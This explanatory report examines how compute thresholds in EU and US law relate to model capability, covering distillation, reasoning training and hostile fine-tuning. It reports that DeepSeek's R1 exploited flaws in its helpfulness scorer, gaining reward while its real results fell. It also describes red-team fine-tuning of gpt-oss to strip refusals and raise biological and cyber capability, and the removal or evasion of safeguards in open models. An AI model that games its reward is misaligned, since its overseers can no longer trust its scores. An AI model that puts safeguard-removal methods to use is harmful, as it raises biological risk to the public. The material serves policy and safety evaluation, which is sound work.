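**Fine-tuning** an existing model to improve its general ability takes far more compute than teaching it a narrow task. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate from scaling-law data that a developer needs 14.4% more training compute to reduce a model's loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or another 2.2 trillion tokens of training. The figure is a poor guide to the compute needed to teach narrow skills or remove refusals, because loss is an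 average over all kinds of text and may barely change even when one dangerous ability changes a great deal.

**Model reuse** includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new system learns from both a trained system's demonstrations and its own practice, and may surpass the trained system. In reincarnation, developers use an earlier system to speed up the training of its successor. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of about 10-fold for kickstarting. For reincarnation, they cite 10- to 15-fold savings to match the earlier system but only 2- to 5-fold to surpass it.

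All these savings leave out the teacher's compute. Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind explain in a joint 2025 article that a full account of distillation includes training the teacher, running it to produce material for the student, and training the student. If the 70-billion-parameter model teaches a student with 8 billion parameters, and both process a trillion tokens, running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22. Together they come to about 3% of the compute used in the teacher's original training, and most of that 3% is used to run the teacher.

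Running the teacher and training this student together take more than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. The student still falls below that threshold because, for models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates the student's weights. Providers use a broader count, which can include running the teacher, when they check whether a model has reached 10^25 FLOP.

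The makers of Apertus distilled three small models from their 8-billion-parameter model. Judging by the compute figures in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), producing all three took about 12% of the compute used to pretrain the larger model. This includes the compute for running the larger model during distillation, which the three small models shared.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation is worth doing. They trained teachers and students of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and measured how well the students predicted text. Distillation used compute more efficiently than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. Training the student directly was more efficient if the teacher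 would have been trained just for that student. A stronger teacher could also produce a worse student, because the student could not learn to imitate it.

These experiments gave students the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, which customers of a closed model often cannot see. They also measured general text prediction, so they do not rule out a bigger advantage on particular skills. But on this evidence, distillation saves compute mainly for people who do not have to spend it on the teacher. If the teacher is above the threshold, a regulator can examine at least that model, unless its developer keeps it private and sells only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that catching such a developer depends on whether regulators check for models that are never released.

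**Model expansion** needs much less to start with. A developer trains a small model, adds new parameters and continues training the larger network, which learns faster because part of it already works. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the enlarged model matched one trained from scratch while using about half as much compute in total, and training the small model took only 1% of that total. With the same saving, a developer could use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that would otherwise take 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, staying below the EU's systemic-risk threshold without using anyone else's weights.

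Estimates of the compute saved by expansion range from 20% to 76%. The highest comes from an image-recognition model. The same experiments found savings of 39% and 60% for two language models, which were tiny by current standards. Even a 76% saving reduces compute only about fourfold. Expansion could therefore help a developer that is already close to a threshold, but it would not enable a small group to train a leading model.

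**Extra inference** requires a trained model, but the developer can train it with less compute and compensate by using more compute for each answer. This method also doesn't require a large model to exist first.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. For years, developers tended to make their models too large for the amount of text they had. In 2022, the Chinchilla researchers found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter, and they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1.4 trillion tokens (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A model with this balance is usually called "compute-optimal".

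For 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, the Chinchilla ratio gives a model with about 230 billion parameters, trained on about 4.6 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example uses the same training compute but has more than 200 tokens per parameter. In theory it should predict text slightly less well than the larger model, but it needs less than a third of the compute to generate each token, since inference takes 2 × P FLOP per token.

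The developer of a smaller model can make up the lost quality by training it for longer. Suppose the smaller model needs twice the training compute to catch up. The developer spends an extra 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on training and saves about 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP on every token the model later generates, so the savings exceed the extra training compute after about 20 trillion tokens. That can be worthwhile for a popular service, but not for a little-used research model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) finds that the best model becomes smaller and is trained for longer as expected use grows. In its experiments, quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter, although the usual scaling formula overestimated the gains from so much text.

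Heavy commercial use therefore gives developers a reason to use more training compute than the minimum needed to reach a given level of ability, which brings their models closer to the legal thresholds.

A model trained with less compute can also catch up with a larger one by using more compute per request. Pistillo and Villalobos note that, for compute-optimal models, the compute needed to generate a token grows with the square root of training compute. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute therefore has about a tenth of the parameters and uses about a tenth as much compute per token. They estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times its normal compute per request to catch up, so each answer would take 10 to 100 times as much compute as one from the larger model.

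Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the extra inference compute may deter developers from avoiding thresholds in this way. It probably would deter a company with millions of customers, but it is less likely to deter someone who wants only a few answers. Replacing a compute-optimal model of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP with one of 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP saves about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP in training. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the extra inference uses up that saving only after 140 million to 1.5 billion answers. A group that wanted help with a single attack would need far fewer.

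That calculation assumes that the estimated exchange rate holds for the task. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the benefit usually levels off beyond this point, except in mathematics and programming, where more inference can substitute for another factor of 10 to 100 in training compute. A group that can download a strong model has little reason to substitute inference for training, because someone else has already trained the model.

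### What the totals cannot show

All these calculations measure only compute, so they can't be used to tell whether the resulting model is dangerous. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, whether the text is radiology reports or material about making nerve agents.

Equal amounts of compute can also bring very different gains in ability. The article by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers argues that reasoning training now improves a model much more per FLOP than further pretraining does, provided the base model is already strong. When pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the total, total FLOP was a reasonable indication of capability. As reasoning training takes a larger share, two models with the same total may differ more in what they can do. Connecting a model to a web browser or programming tools can also make it more capable without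 adding to its training compute.

Like Heim and Koessler, the article would still use the total to decide which models to examine, because the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear first in the models with the most compute. But a modification that adds little to the total may still be harmful, so somebody has to test the modified model to find out.

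## Experiments on fine-tuning open models

A fine-tuned model can score higher than its base model on a test of dangerous knowledge for three reasons. Fine-tuning may have brought out knowledge that the base model held but used unreliably, added knowledge that it lacked, or removed refusals to questions that it was already able to answer. The difference matters for compute thresholds because the developer of a large model can look for hidden knowledge and fragile refusals before release, but the knowledge someone adds later depends on the material and money that person can find.

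*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training after pretraining as eliciting a capability if it makes the model more reliable at something it could already do, and as creating one if it lets the model do something it could not do before. Learning from examples and reinforcement learning can each do either. If fine-tuning takes a model from solving a problem once in 50 attempts to solving it almost every time, the model has become much more useful, but by this definition it has probably gained no new capability.

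Anyone with a little skill can cheaply remove an open model's refusals. How much danger that adds depends on how often the model already refused, and many leading open models seldom do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which an AI company presents its first open-weight model, compares 13 open models on 398 high-risk biological requests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the requests, Reflection's Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, but none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. The test counts any substantive reply as an answer, even a wrong one, so it measures how often a model answers but not how useful its answers are.

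### Gains measured in equivalent compute

By 2023 researchers had found many ways to improve a trained model, but they had tested them on different tasks, so it was hard to tell whether a ten-point gain in mathematics was bigger than a ten-point gain in general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converted these gains into a common unit, the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

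Researchers take a model trained with compute C, apply an improvement and measure the model's score on a test. They then estimate the compute C′ that a developer would need to train an unimproved model to the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training. The table gives this and some of their other estimates.

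| Improvement | Equivalent gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to browse the web (WebGPT) | more than 13 on one question-answering test | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
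| Using a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on one mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science and engineering tests, more than 67 on mathematics tests | about 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | unchanged |

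The fine-tuning in the last row was almost pure elicitation, because it trained InstructGPT to use the abilities it already had in the way people asked. The 0.31% of extra compute did not give it the knowledge of a model trained with 3,900 times as much compute, and on many tests there was no gain. Each compute-equivalent gain in the table therefore applies only to one model and one test, and a regulator cannot multiply a model's training compute by it to get a corrected total.

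Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took results from other papers and often had only enough data for a lower bound. They say they lack high confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative taken together. They also suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that developers should apply precautions while a model is still somewhat below the level of ability they consider dangerous, to leave room for improvements that others find later.

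Policy writers quickly took up the review, and two publications from 2025 cite it without adding new measurements. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises its findings as improvements worth about five times the pretraining compute for less than 1% of the cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements make models three times as efficient each year, but notes that nearly all the methods in the review date from 2022 and 2023.

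*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses new data to estimate how well the best fine-tuned models perform for a given amount of pretraining compute. It finds that their performance rises fairly steadily with compute. The raw scores of base models do not rise as steadily, and a base model trained with more compute often does worse than another trained with less. The gap between a base model and its fine-tuned versions also varies by task. The fairly steady rise among the best fine-tuned models supports the view that pretraining compute indicates how capable a model could become, which makes the case for compute thresholds stronger than the 2023 ratios suggest.

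Further training still improves strong open models. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model made from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. By its developers' own figures, the new model averaged 71.9 over four groups of tests, up from about 65 for the original. The original scored slightly below 71.9 when given four times the compute per answer. The tests covered ordinary, harmless tasks, and nobody has converted the gain into equivalent training compute.

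### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier safety tests of open models had a basic flaw because they measured how often the released version refused, and an attacker does not have to use that version.

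The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for chips, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers used the company's reinforcement-learning tools to improve the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the other category of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from a dangerous level and did not expect fine-tuning to change that.

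They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already classed o3 as below "High" risk, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would therefore presumably be below "High" too.

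On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. It did well on written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four other tests, from SecureBio, it roughly equalled o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. On most of the tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well as the version OpenAI was about to release.

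Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a web browser, rather than to new biological knowledge. On a test that asks for long answers about the stages of a biological attack, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts. Comparing only these two scores would greatly overestimate what the training taught the model.

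The cybersecurity results fit this explanation. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the web was little help in solving them, so neither removing refusals nor adding browsing could improve its results much. After the researchers trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks before the experiment, and a little more training on hacking did not fix these weaknesses.

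OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

### How far to trust the result

The outside review matters because OpenAI was testing a product that it wanted to release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the method under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations, including most of those it considered urgent. The recommendations were limited to what OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether the company should release the weights.

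METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI defined High. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model was about as capable as o3, but not how far o3 was from the High threshold. The gap may have been small. METR notes that o3 had already exceeded the experts' score on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI was treating a later product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology when it released gpt-oss.

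The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. No one involved needs to intend harm. The European guidelines on downstream modifiers have no rule for such successive modifications.

Wallace and colleagues note that a real attacker might do better, because their own training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more advanced relative to them than it was. Their most important caveat is that if each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless by comparison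 while the series as a whole moves up to High.

### Stronger open models in 2026

No public study appears to have repeated OpenAI's experiment on the much stronger open models of 2026, and some developers use a less demanding test. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and so leaves out hostile fine-tuning. Many criminals fit that assumption, but one expert could remove the safeguards and share the resulting model with everyone else.

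Reflection AI's biological tests compare Beam with 12 other open models, and also use the models' ordinary versions. The results still give an idea of how much knowledge someone modifying a model can now start from. The human figures below come from experts, who in most of the tests answered only questions matched to their own specialities.

| SecureBio test | Beam | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
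| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% |
| Practical virology, text questions only | 52% | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% |

All 13 models beat the experts on the test about human pathogens, and the weakest scored 48.3%. They did so without hostile fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may add little for somebody who wants answers to questions like these.

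Reflection AI nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that does not materially change the threat compared with similar open models. That may well be true of Beam, but comparing each model with those already public cannot detect the gradual rise that Wallace and colleagues warned about, because the point of comparison rises too. Testing models against a fixed level of ability would detect it.

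### Models that never learned the material

If the danger comes from what the base model already knows, a developer could try to keep that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on versions from which they had removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

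A program searched every document for words from a list of warning terms. The stricter version discarded any document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. In a milder version, used for the final part of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much compute as the training.

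The researchers had to correct the public test of biological knowledge before using it, because a model could get 46% of the four-option questions right just by choosing the longest answer. On the corrected versions, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and in one format they did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Those safeguards can even fail by accident. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of them, but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

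This is a large improvement on a very weak starting point. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training text, and the fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands, but they expect good training material to be harder to get. The harmless substitute texts in the experiment and the accompanying tests had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

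Later experiments support the general finding but differ on the size of the effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. It compared filtering with unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge after pretraining. When whole documents were removed, as in O'Brien and colleagues' work, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover the knowledge as with unlearning. Removing individual tokens raised this to 13 times. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size, but larger models also recovered the knowledge with less data relative to their pretraining.

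*Deep Ignorance* had found that removing whole documents gave a more than tenfold advantage. The two experiments used different comparison safeguards and different measures of recovery, so their results do not contradict each other, but a developer should not rely on any single multiple.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded either all viral proteins or only those from viruses that infect humans. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, although larger models needed more compute. Filtering therefore only delays an attacker who has the data. State laws leave out small specialised biological models, and filtering cannot be relied on to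 make up for the missing legal duties.

Active suppression may lengthen the delay. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically pushed them away from the unwanted knowledge. An attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone to make a 1-billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one.

Partial filtering seems to do much less. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biological data sets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without the same cuts, and found no sign that gpt-oss was weaker in biology than its general ability would suggest. They took this to mean that the filtering brought no easy gain in safety, but also that an attacker might gain little by training the model on the kind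 of text that was filtered out.

However strictly its training data is filtered, a model can still use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions whose answers were in the summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the right summary. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers add that a person who can find the relevant paper could also read it without a model, which limits how much extra help the model provides.

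Filtering also does not make refusals last. Models that other researchers had trained without toxic and generally harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

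Apart from OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, all these experiments used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open language models. Reflection AI's Beam has about 501 billion parameters, with about 23 billion active for each token. Its pretraining filters removed duplicates, personal data and sexual material. The company has deferred filters for particular harms until future models, so experiments on Beam could not show whether the ignorance such filters produce would last in a model of its size.

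### From test scores to laboratory work

Someone who wants to make a weapon needs practical skill as well as correct answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biological questions.

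The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that is not dangerous and that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

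Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further on average in the tasks they did not finish.

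When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that access to models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have hindered participants slightly or helped them considerably, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the central tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which was lower than planned.

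The effect was smaller than the models' good test scores had led people to expect. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because the tests consist of expert questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

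The trial ran from June to August 2025, and o3 was among the models available from the start. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss had roughly equalled o3 on SecureBio's tests, so a beginner using that version of gpt-oss would probably not have got much further in the lab. The result is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial.

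There is much less evidence on people using newer open models. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model that did better than Beam on several of the biology tests. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert gave nine of the Beam plans and eight of the Kimi plans a score of zero. The Beam plans averaged 0.4 and the Kimi plans 6.6, but one Kimi plan scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

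Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A trial of twenty people is too small to establish that, especially without a control group working without a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes comparing people who have a model with people who don't as the basis of such a trial. The participant who scored 56 also deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets, because the median user's failure is only modest reassurance when one success could kill many people. A larger trial would be needed to find out whether that person was lucky, unusually able or unusually good at using the model. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials with more capable models.

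## Experiments on distillation and reasoning training

OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss added little new ability, partly because the company had already trained the model extensively on long tasks. A base model without such training can gain much more. The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025, it released the weights of a reasoning model, R1, and six smaller models distilled from it. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how the company made these models and what the training cost.

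### How reinforcement learning builds reasoning

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It first made a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions to imitate. The training repeated these steps:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with one numerical answer or a programming task with test cases.
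2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A simple program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and the required layout. It does not judge the reasoning.
4. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group by calculating (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. It changes the weights so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely, and it limits the size of each change.

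Suppose a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model can solve a problem once in 100 attempts, only about 15% of groups will contain a correct one. The method therefore needs a base model that already sometimes succeeds.

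V3-Base was good enough to learn from its own attempts at problems. At the start, it solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. After about 5.3 million attempts at training problems, the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9%. Its answers had become much longer, and it had begun to go back and check its work without being shown how.

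Weaker base models gained less. DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics worked, but the model reached only 22.3% on AIME 2024. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* also stresses the need for a very strong base model, but says researchers don't really know which of its properties matter.

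R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand tidied-up examples of reasoning and then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. When DeepSeek used a second model to score helpfulness, R1's reward kept rising while its results in programming contests fell, because it was exploiting flaws in the scoring. Software engineering tests were so slow that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering. Training a model to do laboratory biology this way would presumably be even harder, since no program can check within seconds whether a virus has grown.

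### The compute behind R1

V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 37 billion active parameters, so the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek reports that training V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours (cited in Simon Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*). All the reasoning training for R1 and R1-Zero took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total. DeepSeek puts the cost of that reasoning training at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

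The share of FLOP is probably below 5%, because chips run less efficiently when a model spends much of its time generating text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning. On that assumption, the reasoning training took between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1% to 3% of the base model's compute. For comparison, the reasoning training of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 140,000 hours on similar chips and roughly 10^23 FLOP, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*.

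Before DeepSeek published its chip-hours, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gave a much higher estimate for R1 of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the base model's compute. The estimate assumed that the model had generated about 2 trillion tokens. But R1-Zero's training would have generated only about 0.2 trillion tokens even if every attempt had run to the maximum length.

R1 therefore took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in all, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of the threshold in the American state laws. A company that downloaded V3-Base and repeated the reasoning training would have used less than a tenth of the compute at which the EU's one-third rule makes a modifier a provider.

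This supports the claim that a developer can reach high capability while staying below a compute threshold, at least in mathematics and programming. Those subjects are not dangerous in themselves, but DeepSeek warns that R1's better reasoning could make a harmful plan more workable if someone gets past the model's safeguards.

### Ability gained per FLOP

Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind policy writers based their argument about reasoning training mainly on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and the article argues that using the same amount of compute for further pretraining would barely have changed the scores.

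OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o or said how much compute it used, so this comparison is partly guesswork. Some of the improvement also comes from o1 using more compute for each answer. R1-Zero is better evidence because DeepSeek has published the base model, the chip-hours and the scores. The article also cites R1-Zero, but uses the old estimate that reasoning training took a fifth of the base model's compute. The lower figure makes the gain per FLOP look even larger.

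Reasoning training may not keep producing such large gains from so little compute. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that these gains were possible because developers had started from a very low level of reinforcement learning. He estimates from OpenAI's results that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute. If this also held for R1, such an improvement would bring its reasoning training to between 2.6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, above every threshold in the laws.

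A threshold is therefore most likely to miss the early stages of reasoning training, when a little compute brings a large gain. A developer that keeps scaling up reasoning training will eventually cross the threshold if the law counts reinforcement learning, as the European and state laws do. According to the 2025 article by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers, reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the training compute of leading models.

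### Students of R1

DeepSeek created the training data by having a partly trained version of R1 answer a large set of problems several times each and keeping only the answers that were correct and readable. This gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families to predict this text one token at a time. This method requires only the teacher model's text, not its weights or its probabilities for each token. Because the text includes the intermediate steps, the student model learns to write out such steps for new problems.

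The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, and each student went through them two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter student, this comes to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen base model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, to see which method worked better.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
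| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student with 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Same 32-billion base model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation worked better on every test, even though the reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps, about as many as R1-Zero's. The student could learn from solutions that a much larger model had already found, while the model trained without a teacher had to find good solutions through its own attempts, about five million of them if each step was the same size as R1-Zero's.

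The smallest student solved three times as many of the AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse than GPT-4o on the science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Learning to reason step by step seems to have helped less where the student also needed a lot of knowledge. A small distilled model with a high mathematics score may therefore be little help with biology.

### A thousand examples

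In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how few examples a student model needs. They collected about 59,000 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out a solution to each. They then picked 1,000 that were well formatted, difficult and spread over many subjects, and used them to fine-tune a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. That would cost about $14 at the price DeepSeek assumed, and it required at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers also made it work longer on each problem. Its teacher scored 60.0%, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem exam.

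The choice of examples mattered. Training on 1,000 random examples gave only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 chip-hours. Gemini, the teacher, had to solve all 59,000 questions before the researchers could choose among them, so the well-known figure of 1,000 examples leaves out most of the teacher's work.

Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions reached the right answer, yet the student still improved. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model's pretraining data already contained much reasoning, and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports on the same model, also describes reasoning as latent in the pretrained weights. On this view, s1 mostly elicited an existing ability, which the base model's developer could have discovered before release for a few dollars.

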